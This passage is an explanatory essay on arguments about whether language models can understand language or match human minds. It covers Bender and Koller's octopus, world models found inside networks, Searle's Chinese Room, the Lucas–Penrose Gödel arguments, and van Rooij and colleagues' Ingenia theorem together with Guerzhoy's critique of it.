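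Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, separates two claims in the octopus argument. The first is that a model without contact with the world cannot learn to write accurately about it from any feasible amount of text. This claim can be tested, and GPT-3's success at arithmetic is evidence against it. Guerzhoy suggests that either larger models were still improving or a model of the world "(or something like it)" can be learned from text. The second claim is that predicting text is the wrong kind of activity to produce meaning at all, and no test score is evidence for or against this claim.

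Bender and Koller argued that even a very large amount of text would not be enough, because people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Descartes likewise assumed that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action. But a system that has learned a rule can answer questions it has never encountered, as GPT-3 did with most three-digit sums.

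Current chat models can give sensible advice about bears and comment in detail on a catapult design. This is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than it looks, because companies also train these models on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller excluded such cases, accepting that photographs could supply some meaning and that a model might learn what Java programs do if the code came with tests that pair inputs with outputs. GPT-3's arithmetic is a cleaner test because GPT-3 learned only from text.

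They also discussed programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as other translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggested another interpretation, that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who responds this way to every such success no longer predicts what machines will fail to do, and holds a position much like Searle's.

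### World models inside language models

A *world model* is an internal representation of the situation a text describes, which a system uses to predict what comes next. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that intelligence needs world models and that language models lack them. Guerzhoy replies that a large enough network could in principle represent one, so the dispute is over whether a network can learn one from text. Researchers can investigate this by looking inside trained networks.

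In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, written as symbols such as "E3". They gave it no picture or description of the board, yet they could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with high accuracy. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network usually predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves.

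In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced this with a representation of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another.

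Other experiments have found models that predict well without an accurate picture of what they are predicting. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map they implied contained streets that don't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours. In 2025, they trained a network of the same type on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits very accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The law that best fitted its answers made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different laws.

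These results count against the premise that form alone carries too little information. A list of Othello moves depends on the board, so a system that predicts the moves well can learn a lot about the board. How much it learns varies, and accurate predictions don't guarantee that it has learned much. The taxi network also suggests that changing the situation and checking whether the predictions change correctly is a better test than small talk. Bender and Koller's bear was a test of this kind.

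One could reply that the Othello network has learned only a pattern with the same structure as a board. It has no way to receive an image, so it could not point to square E3 on a real board. If meaning requires that ability, the network has not learned the meaning of "E3". But it can still choose legal moves, so a system may lack meaning in this sense and still do the task.

### What people can and cannot imagine

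Searle imagines a program running without understanding and concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding. Descartes made the opposite inference. He could not imagine a mechanism that conversed, and concluded that nobody would ever build one. The two inferences can fail in different ways.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo distinguished three cases in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993). A person finds something conceivable if they can imagine a situation in which they take it to be true. They find it inconceivable if every situation they can imagine seems to make it false, as with a round square. Often neither holds, and the person cannot tell whether it is possible. Descartes was in this third position, because he had imagined some machines that fail to converse but had not seen that every possible machine must fail. In Dennett's terms, Descartes's prediction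 rested on a failure of imagination. Dennett thought that philosophers' sense of what is silly limits them as much as their insight into logic does.

Searle's response to the systems reply may rest on an unreliable intuition. He wrote that he could hardly imagine how anyone outside the grip of an ideology could think that a man together with bits of paper understands Chinese. But his picture of a man with some baskets of symbols leaves out the scale of the program. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses each in about two arithmetic operations for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. A man doing one operation a second would take about 11,000 years to produce each token. Few people can reliably judge by intuition whether a process that large could understand Chinese.

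Paul and Patricia Churchland made this point with a parody in 1990. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic moves a magnet back and forth in a dark room, sees no light and declares that electromagnetic waves could never produce any. The waves are there, but the magnet would have to move about a hundred million million times faster to make them visible. Searle objected that waves have physical effects, whereas syntax is abstract and has none. That is true of a program as a list of rules, but a computer running it is a physical object and has physical effects. It is not obvious from the nature of the rules whether those effects include understanding.

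In *Does Conceivability Entail Possibility?* (2002), David Chalmers defends a limited inference from what people can conceive to what is possible. He distinguishes what seems coherent at first from what would still seem coherent after ideal reflection, and he thinks only the second is a reliable guide to possibility. For example, someone may think they have imagined a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture when they have only pictured mathematicians announcing one. However, nobody can be sure that their own reflection has been ideal.

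Chalmers's best-known example is the zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without consciousness. He holds that zombies are conceivable and therefore logically possible. Dennett replies that people who think they can conceive of one have not imagined it in enough detail. Yet Chalmers believes that a computer organised in the right way would be conscious, because he thinks the actual laws of nature connect consciousness with organisation. On his view, a zombie could exist only in a world with different laws.

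The same distinction applies to Searle's argument. If people really can conceive of a program running without understanding, that would refute strong AI as he defined it, the view that understanding is by its nature nothing but running the program. It would not show that running the program fails to produce understanding under the actual laws of nature. Searle draws this further conclusion when he says that no artificial brain could produce a mind just by running a program. To support it, he needs evidence about which features of neurons give rise to thought, and he admits that scientists know little about this.

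### When the question is about a word

Conceptual arguments are strongest against claims that one thing amounts to another by definition. An imaginary case can refute such a claim even if nobody could ever build it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible typed conversation of up to an hour and looks up the next one. If a conversation has 1,000 characters, drawn from 30 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ candidates to sort through, so the machine is infeasible in practice. But it is logically possible, and it would pass Turing's test with, in Block's words, the intelligence of a toaster. So "intelligent" cannot mean "able to pass the test". Passing may still be very good evidence of intelligence, because any machine that people can build must pass in some other way.

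Someone also has to decide what an experiment measures. Suppose two people know everything the octopus would write and exactly how its brain produces it. One says the octopus understands English, and the other denies it because the octopus could not pick out a coconut. Further observation will not settle their disagreement, since they already agree on all the facts. They could make progress by asking what they want the word "understands" for. A traveller who needs directions may care only that the answers are right, but a parent hiring a babysitter for a child who is allergic to coconut needs someone who can recognise coconut.

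Turing was impatient with such questions. He thought that defining "think" by common usage would reduce the matter to an opinion poll, and he replaced the question with his imitation game. He also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. But people might speak this way only because the word's meaning had changed, which would leave the critic's original question unanswered.

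Analyzing a word may also show that the answer depends on facts nobody has yet discovered. "Bachelor" means an unmarried man, so we can know without investigation that no bachelor is married. On Kripke's account, people needed chemistry to learn what "water" named. If "understanding" works like "bachelor", philosophers may be able to settle whether a program could understand by examining the definition. If it works like "water", the word picks out whatever goes on in people when they plainly understand something. To tell whether a language model understands, we would then need to know what that process is and whether the model has it too.

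## Does Gödel's theorem show that minds can do what no machine can?

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that minds can do what no machine can, using a theorem rather than an imaginary case like the Chinese Room or the octopus. Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some truth unproved. Lucas claimed that a person can recognise this truth, but a machine that follows the rules cannot. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument in two books. Gödel's proof is not in dispute, so the question is whether the bridging premises that connect it with minds and machines are true.

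### The two theorems

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all stated precisely enough that a computer can check any derivation. The system is consistent if no statement and its negation can both be proved in it. If one contradiction can be proved, so can every other statement.

Gödel's first theorem is that every consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic has a true sentence of arithmetic that is not provable in it. To find such a sentence, he first turned formulas into numbers. Suppose 1 stands for the symbol "0" and 2 stands for "=". The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which we can code as

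2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90

and recover by factorising 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a number too. Checking a proof is then a calculation, and "number *y* codes a proof of formula number *x*" is a statement of arithmetic.

Next, Gödel needed a sentence about its own number. Consider this formula, in which *n* is a blank:

No number codes a proof of what you get by putting *n* into formula number *n*.

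This formula has a number as well, say *k*. Putting *k* into the blank produces a sentence, *G*:

No number codes a proof of what you get by putting *k* into formula number *k*.

But putting *k* into formula number *k* gives *G* itself. So *G* is true if and only if it is not provable in the system.

Suppose *G* were provable. Some number would code the proof, and a calculation with that number would show, within the system, that *G* is false, so the system would be inconsistent. Therefore, if the system is consistent, *G* is not provable, which means *G* is true. As Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Gödel needed a slightly stronger condition than consistency to show that the negation of *G* is not provable either. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

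The second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind contains a proof of its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside the system, so this statement is provable there:

If the system is consistent, then *G*.

If the system's consistency were provable too, *G* would follow immediately, but *G* is not provable in a consistent system.

### Lucas's argument

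Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A machine works by a finite set of definite rules, so the truths of arithmetic it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
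4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same is true of any other machine that somebody proposes as a model of the mind.
6. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect. He described the argument as a game in which a *mechanist*, someone who believes the mind is a machine, specifies a machine and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add that sentence as a new axiom, but the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. A rule that adds infinitely many such sentences doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence too.

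Turing had replied to this kind of argument in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once, since another machine might produce the sentence that the first could not. Lucas answered that he did not need to beat all machines at once, because the mechanist claims that a person is equivalent to one particular machine, and a single difference, however trivial, refutes that claim. This is a good answer to Turing, but it depends on Lucas being able to find a difference for every machine the mechanist proposes.

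### Can a person see that the sentence is true?

Hilary Putnam objected to the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The system can also prove this conditional, so seeing that it is true does not distinguish the person from the machine. To assert the Gödel sentence outright, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians can establish this for some systems, but a system that matched a human mind would be so complicated that nobody could tell by looking that it was consistent.

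Lucas at first answered that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, because people reject contradictions when they notice them, whereas every statement is provable in an inconsistent system. He gave another answer in *Satan stultified* (2003, first published 1968). A mechanist who claims that a system *T* is equivalent to Lucas must accept that *T* is consistent, since otherwise it could not be equivalent to him. Lucas can also ask the mechanist whether *T*'s Gödel sentence is provable in *T*. If it is, *T* is inconsistent and is not a model of Lucas. If it isn't, *T* must be consistent, since the sentence would be provable in an inconsistent system. Lucas can then assert the Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot do.

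But the mechanist's answer gives Lucas information that the machine does not have. If someone gave the machine the same information, it could derive the sentence too, since it can already prove the conditional. Lucas held that a machine which takes account of new facts about itself becomes a different machine, whereas a conscious mind needs no extra part to do so. But a computer that stores a new sentence in its memory still has the same parts and the same program. It can derive more than before, as can a person who has just learned something.

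Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Gödel's theorems rule out only a combination of three claims about a program:

- It can prove everything that I can prove.
- I can prove that it includes simple arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything it proves is something I can prove.

A mechanist can keep the first claim and give up one of the others. On this view, I may be a machine whose program is too complex for me to discover.

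Lucas made two replies. The first was that mechanism has no content if its defenders never specify which machine a person is. This is too strong, because we can have reason to think that a system follows definite rules without being able to work out everything it will do. For example, an engineer can copy every parameter of a language model without knowing everything it would ever assert. The second reply was that Lucas could show, for each program in turn, that he was not that program, so it was inconsistent to maintain that he was one of them. This assumes the point in dispute, because Lucas can rule out a program only if he can establish that it is consistent, and Benacerraf suggests that Lucas could not do this for his own program.

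### Machines that make mistakes

In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that Gödel's theorem and similar results show, in effect, that an infallible machine cannot also be intelligent. He added that these results set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that can make mistakes. Mathematicians make mistakes and correct them, and a machine might do the same.

Lucas thought his argument still applied to a fallible machine that corrected itself, because it would accept and withdraw statements by definite rules, so he could construct a Gödel sentence for it. He also considered a machine with inconsistent rules that, whenever it proved both a statement and its negation, kept whichever had the shorter proof. He dismissed this method as arbitrary, since a reasonable person who finds a contradiction looks for the faulty assumption and gives it up.

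However, his first step fails for some machines that correct themselves. One such machine examines every computer program in turn. It asserts that each one will run forever, but keeps running them all and withdraws the assertion about any program that stops. It changes its answer about each program at most once and ends up with the right one. Yet no formal system proves exactly the assertions that the machine never withdraws, because such a system would let us solve Turing's halting problem. A Gödel sentence amounts to the claim that a certain search for a proof will run forever, so the machine asserts the Gödel sentence of every consistent system and never withdraws it. Putnam and E. Mark Gold both studied procedures of this kind in 1965.

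This machine does mathematics poorly, since it only guesses and usually cannot tell whether a guess is final. Lucas could say that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning does better, but he conceded that people cannot be completely certain that even simple arithmetic is consistent, and that they would revise it if they found a contradiction. The first step of his argument is false if producing something as true means asserting it and never having to withdraw it. If it means proving it beyond any possible revision, his concession makes it unclear whether people can produce the Gödel sentences he needs.

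Penrose (1996) accepted that individual mathematicians often make errors, but said that his argument concerned what people can perceive in principle. Mathematicians can usually correct their errors, given enough time, and he asked how they could approach an ideal that lies beyond computation if they were only computers. The guessing machine does so by computation alone, correcting its errors as it approaches a set of truths that no program can list. Penrose also warned that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. A critic need not claim that it is, because proofs can be reliable enough for science even if the people who write them are fallible.

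### Penrose's argument from our own soundness

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a new argument that does not require anyone to inspect a system and find it consistent. It assumes instead that we know our own methods of proof to be *sound*, meaning that they never lead to a false conclusion. Penrose's 1996 summary comes to this:

1. Suppose that a formal system *F* contains every method of proof that people can in principle use. In short, "I am *F*."
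2. Our methods of proof are sound, so *F* is sound.
3. Let *F′* be *F* with the extra assumption "I am *F*". If I am *F*, then *F′* is sound too.
4. So the Gödel sentence of *F′* is true, but not provable in *F′*.
5. I have just shown that this sentence is true if I am *F*. But *F′* is supposed to contain everything that I can show on that assumption.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*, whichever formal system *F* may be.

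This version avoids Putnam's objection because the soundness of *F* follows from the supposition that I am *F*. It would also apply to a system that scientists discovered by studying the brain, provided they could say what the system was.

Feferman, a logician, found several technical errors in the book. For example, Penrose had written that adding its Gödel sentence to a consistent system as an axiom keeps the system consistent. Feferman's counterexample starts with the standard axioms of arithmetic and adds the false axiom that they are inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged system is consistent. But its Gödel sentence implies that the enlarged system is consistent, and therefore that the standard axioms are too, which contradicts the added axiom. Penrose accepted the corrections, and he and Feferman agreed that they left the main argument intact.

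Feferman still thought the argument did nothing to support its conclusion, although he too found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer. Penrose had suggested that people recognise a system as sound by understanding what its axioms are about. Feferman pointed out that logicians can also show that one system is consistent if another is, and sometimes have better reasons to trust the other system. So a person may recognise that a Gödel sentence is true without the kind of insight Penrose had in mind.

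David Chalmers raised a more serious objection in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), which reconstructs the argument. He traced the problem to the assumption that we know we are sound, which can produce a contradiction without any assumption about machines. The sentence "I cannot prove this sentence" is an example. If I could prove it, it would be true, because I am sound, and so I could not prove it. Therefore I cannot prove it. But that is what the sentence states, so I have just proved it. If Penrose's assumptions about proof are already contradictory, the contradiction in his sixth step is no reason to reject "I am *F*".

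Penrose replied that he had applied soundness only to statements that a particular computation never stops. "I cannot prove this sentence" is such a statement only if the speaker's proofs come from a computation, so he thought his argument avoided the paradox. He described an imaginary being that judges only such statements and is always right, and he saw no contradiction in its believing that it is always right.

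Later logicians tried to make the argument precise. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply even to statements about truth and provability. Restricting the final conclusions does not remove this need, because the reasoning that leads to them still uses "sound" and "I am *F*". *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. A modified version reaches Penrose's conclusion, but only by relying on a feature of the theory that the paper considers pathological. Penrose's further assumptions about human proof are therefore not secure, although Gödel's theorem is.

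### Gödel's more cautious conclusion

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof people could ever conceive would solve them. His examples were Diophantine problems, which concern whole-number solutions to equations.

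To see why, suppose that everything people could ever prove is the output of one machine, and that this output is consistent and includes simple arithmetic. The machine has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the machine cannot prove. People can prove only what the machine can, so they cannot prove the sentence either, and it is a problem they can never solve. Such problems therefore exist unless the mind surpasses the machine. Both halves of Gödel's conclusion could also be true, because a mind that surpassed every machine might still be unable to solve some problems.

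In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), Koellner explains that the question compares an idealised human mind with an idealised finite machine. Actual people write down only a finite number of proofs before they die, and a machine could store them all. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) accepted that once he was dead, a computer could reproduce everything he had done, but he was interested in what a living person could still go on to do. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who remarked that it is not obvious what it means to call a mind a finite machine.

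Gödel accepted that there might be a machine that proves exactly what people can prove. People might even discover it by experiment, but they could never prove that it was sound. Penrose thought this very far-fetched, because he could not see how natural selection would have produced a machine that could handle mathematics that played no part in our ancestors' survival. He thought it more likely that evolution had favoured a general ability to understand, which he believed no computer could have. But if a general ability can explain how people came to do advanced mathematics, his objection works only if no such ability is computational, which is the point in dispute.

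According to Lucas, Gödel rejected mechanism because he thought that people can keep devising stronger axioms that no fixed procedure would supply. Gödel had not proved this, since his theorem leaves open whether that ability has a limit.

### What AI mathematics bears on

Penrose also predicted how computers would perform in conversation. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could talk as fluently and intelligently as the robot in his book that discusses mathematics with its maker. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. Feferman likewise wrote that machines cannot share the understanding that mathematicians use to find proofs.

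AI systems have since become very good at difficult mathematics, and people can discuss it with them in ordinary language. Penrose had supported his prediction by pointing out that nobody could store an answer to every possible question and follow-up, but a language model does not work from a list of stored answers.

A system can give a correct answer without having a valid proof. A mathematician can ask for the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the intended one.

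The current abilities of AI systems are strong evidence against the prediction that computers would be weak at mathematics in practice, and they also weaken Penrose's argument from evolution. Companies trained these systems on existing text and problems, yet the systems can solve problems that nobody had solved for them in advance. This suggests that a general computational learning method can lead to advanced mathematics.

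None of this refutes Lucas, who allowed in 1961 that machines might do nearly everything better than people. Every proof in Lean is a derivation in a formal system, and if that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. An AI system could prove every theorem in every journal without proving that sentence. Lucas's claim is about what an ideal mind could do with unlimited time, so no finite list of a machine's successes can contradict it. A machine's failure at an ordinary problem would not support him either, since people fail at such problems too.

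Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complex construction might one day get its own Gödel question right. He would then say that its builders had created a mind, and that it was no longer a machine in his sense, even if it consisted entirely of valves and relays. His argument therefore does not rule out building an artificial mind. Whether anything physical could go beyond computation in this way depends on whether a computer can simulate every physical system, as the physicist David Deutsch has argued it can.

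## Has it been proved that human-level intelligence cannot be learned from data?

Lucas and Penrose argued that no computer program can match the human mind. More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues allowed that the mind may be a program, but argued that engineers could never find such a program, or even a rough imitation of it, by machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they present this as a mathematical proof, which they call the Ingenia theorem after an imaginary engineer. If the proof establishes what they claim, the companies now training language models will not reach AGI with any amount of data and computing power they could realistically buy.

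### Problems that take too long

The theorem is about how the number of steps needed for learning grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of size *n* in at most about *nᶜ* steps, where *c* is a fixed number. Suppose a computer does a billion steps a second and *n* is 100. An algorithm that needs *n*³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second, but one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years.

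For many problems, an answer is easy to check but seems hard to find. For example, anyone can quickly check a finished sudoku, but may have to try many possibilities to fill one in (Quanta Magazine, 2023). NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. If the two classes were the same, some algorithm would quickly solve enormous sudokus, break the best encryption and find proofs of mathematical theorems. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

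A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Mathematicians usually show this by a *reduction*, which is a quick way to solve a known hard problem using any method that solves the new one. If the old problem has no fast solution, neither does the new one.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, *b*, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Ingenia can draw examples from the true distribution of human behaviour, without errors or bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thinking is a computation, so at least one suitable program exists.

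The task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

probability that *A*(*s*) is human-like ≥ |*Bₛ*| ÷ |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here |*B*| is the number of possible behaviours, |*Bₛ*| is the number that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. If a person might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, a program that chooses at random succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do slightly better. The margin *ε*(*n*) can shrink as the description gets longer, but no faster than 1 ÷ *nᵈ* for some fixed *d*. The learning method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that.

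Real engineers have much worse data than Ingenia and want much better results. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore reason that if the task is intractable for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers. They even grant that every candidate program runs quickly, so the difficulty lies in finding a good program rather than in running it.

### The proof

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw examples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and knows that one of two things is true:

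1. Some efficient program no longer than *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time.
2. No program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The problem is to find out which case holds. In the second case, the best program is right with probability at most ½ + 1 ÷ 2^(*nᶜ*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *c* is ½ and *n* is 400, this limit is less than one in a million above ½.

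Telling perfection from coin-tossing would be easy with the perfect program in hand, but nobody has it to begin with, and there are far too many short programs to try them all. A theorem Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 implies that the problem is intractable, on the standard assumption that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, solves every problem in NP.

The reduction then goes as follows:

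1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a situation and the matching *y* as the only human-like behaviour in it, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run Ingenia's method many times, and test each program it produces on new examples.
4. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that clearly beats chance. If no short program beats chance, no run can produce one.
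5. So the test scores reveal which case is true, and Ingenia's method has solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
6. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia has no such method.

The tests in the third step take little computation. For example, 100,000 new examples are almost always enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that only guesses, using a score of 50.5% as the cutoff.

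### What the authors conclude about AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They extend this to single capacities such as language or reasoning, because people use these in an unlimited range of situations too. They also don't think engineers could build the capacities one at a time and then combine them, since that would be a tractable way to build the whole. They call present systems "decoys" and argue that these look human-like in loose tests but not in more rigorous ones, some of which researchers have already done. In Computable, a Dutch-language computing magazine, van Rooij calls creating AGI with human-level cognition "impossible".

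They aim the theorem mainly at the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a tractable procedure that provably finds the target. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who claims certainty. But engineers often succeed with methods that have no such guarantee, so the lack of one is a poor reason to expect failure.

The paper also claims that present systems do not meet even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe. There are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters drawn from 30 symbols. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them were replies that a person might give to some question, a random string would be one of them less than once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. A chat program gives such a reply most of the time. The authors could point out that they define the standard by what happens as situations become more and more complex, but then nothing follows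 from the theorem about situations of any particular size, including the ones that people face.

### Which distribution is hard to learn?

Guerzhoy published a critique as a preprint in 2024 and then, in 2026, in the same journal as the theorem. He argues that van Rooij and colleagues proved something different from what they claimed. Their proof shows that, under standard assumptions, some distributions are too hard to learn even though a computer can quickly generate examples from them. They claimed that the distribution of human behaviour is one of these.

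The gap is in the second step of the reduction, which replaces the examples of human behaviour with an arbitrary case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Ingenia's method has to work on this replacement only if it must be able to learn every distribution, but an engineer who wants human-like behaviour needs only a method that works on human behaviour. The paper describes Perfect-vs-Chance as having "no special connection to human cognition".

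The theorem is therefore a worst-case result, like many theorems about learning. Hirahara and Nanashima point out in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that the standard model of learning is worst-case in two respects, since the learner must succeed for every function in a class and for every distribution of examples.

A proof that a problem is hard does not show that every special case of it is hard. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a computer is given a list of conditions, such as "*x* or not-*y* or *z*", and must decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter meets them all. SAT is NP-hard. In the special case called 2-SAT, each condition mentions only two letters, and a computer can quickly solve cases with millions of conditions. If one condition is "*x* or *y*", making *x* false forces *y* to be true, and the condition "not-*y* or *z*" then forces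 *z* to be true. The conditions conflict only if, for some letter, making it true forces it to be false and making it false forces it to be true, and a computer can check for this by following these chains of forced choices. With three letters in a condition, ruling one out still leaves two ways to meet it, so the computer may have to try both. Learning human behaviour may likewise be an easy special case of learning in general.

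Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition, if *s* were a photograph and *b* a correct label for it. The proof would then show that no feasible method can learn to label the photographs even slightly better than chance. But in 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton included the right label among its five best guesses about 85% of the time. Five random guesses from the 1,000 categories would include it 0.5% of the time.

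A defender might say that photographs have a fixed size, whereas people can deal with an unlimited range of situations. This is a reason to ask what happens as *n* grows, but it does not show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the artificial distributions in the proof.

Complexity theory is also of little use for judging how hard a single target is. For any one yes-or-no question, however difficult, either the very short program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct, even if we don't know which. Similarly, if a human-like program exists, as the theorem assumes, then so does a method that ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but because it exists, AI-by-Learning can be intractable only as a task that covers many different distributions.

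### What a learner has to assume

No method can learn from examples without assuming something about the cases it has not seen. Hume said much the same about learning from experience, and David Wolpert proved a mathematical version in 1996, one of the *no-free-lunch theorems*. A small case shows why they hold. There are eight strings of three bits, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules that label each string 0 or 1. After a learner has seen the labels of five strings, eight rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other three. For any unseen string, four of these rules give 0 and four give 1. If all the rules are equally likely, every prediction has an even chance of being right, whatever method the learner uses.

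The calculation behind these theorems treats every rule as equally likely, including the vast majority that have no pattern, and nobody has reason to think that the world is like this. The theorems therefore do not rule out a general learning method, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that none can exist. A learner can beat chance if its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data, suits the data. For instance, Krizhevsky's network applied the same small filters to every part of a photograph, so what it learned about ears in one corner helped it to recognise ears anywhere else.

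Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that a network's accuracy on new photographs can depend heavily on its training data. They trained one type of network on small photographs in ten categories, first with the correct labels and then with random ones, using the same training method. It learned the training labels almost perfectly both times. On new photographs, it was right more than 85% of the time after training on correct labels, but only about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance, after training on random ones. Since only the labels had changed, they accounted for the difference.

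Other experiments suggest that neural networks have a fairly general bias towards simplicity. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues reported that even untrained language models, whose parameters are random, tend to produce simple sequences. Much real data has simple patterns too, which may help to explain why one kind of network can learn so many different things. Experiments are needed to find out whether this bias is enough for a network to learn everything people do.

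Van Rooij seems to have recognised that such assumptions matter. The Dutch-studies website Neerlandistiek (2024) reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem with the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The published paper concludes that no learning method, present or future, could succeed, but every working learning system relies on additional assumptions.

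### Could someone repair the proof?

To apply the theorem to AGI, someone would still have to prove that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are too hard to learn. One barrier Guerzhoy sees is that such a proof needs a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

The result could depend on how "human-like" is defined. Suppose a woman memorises a secret key and encrypts her diary by hand with a strong cipher. To learn from examples how she would encrypt the next sentence, a machine would have to break the cipher. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used this connection between learning and codebreaking in 1989 to show that some functions are as hard to learn as certain codes are to break. So if "human-like" means able to imitate everything that any person does, part of the task is probably intractable. But the woman's neighbours have human-level intelligence and cannot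 predict her encrypted text either, so this definition is no use for deciding whether a machine could be as intelligent as a person.

Inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others, is another barrier to a proof. A proof that a particular system will fail has to show that its bias does not suit human behaviour, which would take detailed knowledge of both the system and the behaviour. The Ingenia theorem avoids this problem by covering all methods at once, but it can do so only because it also covers all distributions.

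Someone might instead try to prove that no machine could learn some hard subset of human behaviour. Guerzhoy replies that this subset would need a precise definition too. It would also have to matter, since an AI system could fail to learn the diary cipher and still do everything people want from AGI.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-level intelligence can be learned from data. Doing so may still be infeasible, either because it needs too many examples or because the available examples leave out something essential. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to his critique.

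### Five kinds of scepticism

In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they propose. He takes the task to be producing language at a human level, and distinguishes five claims:

1. The task is *uncomputable*, so no program of any kind can do it. Arguments that apply Gödel's theorem directly to AI belong here.
2. The task is *intractable*, so a program could do it in principle but would take too long. Fodor suggested something like this when he argued that people must somehow work out which of their many beliefs a new fact affects, a task that is intractable in general.
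3. The task is *unlearnable*. An efficient program for it exists, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data. The Ingenia argument is his clearest example.
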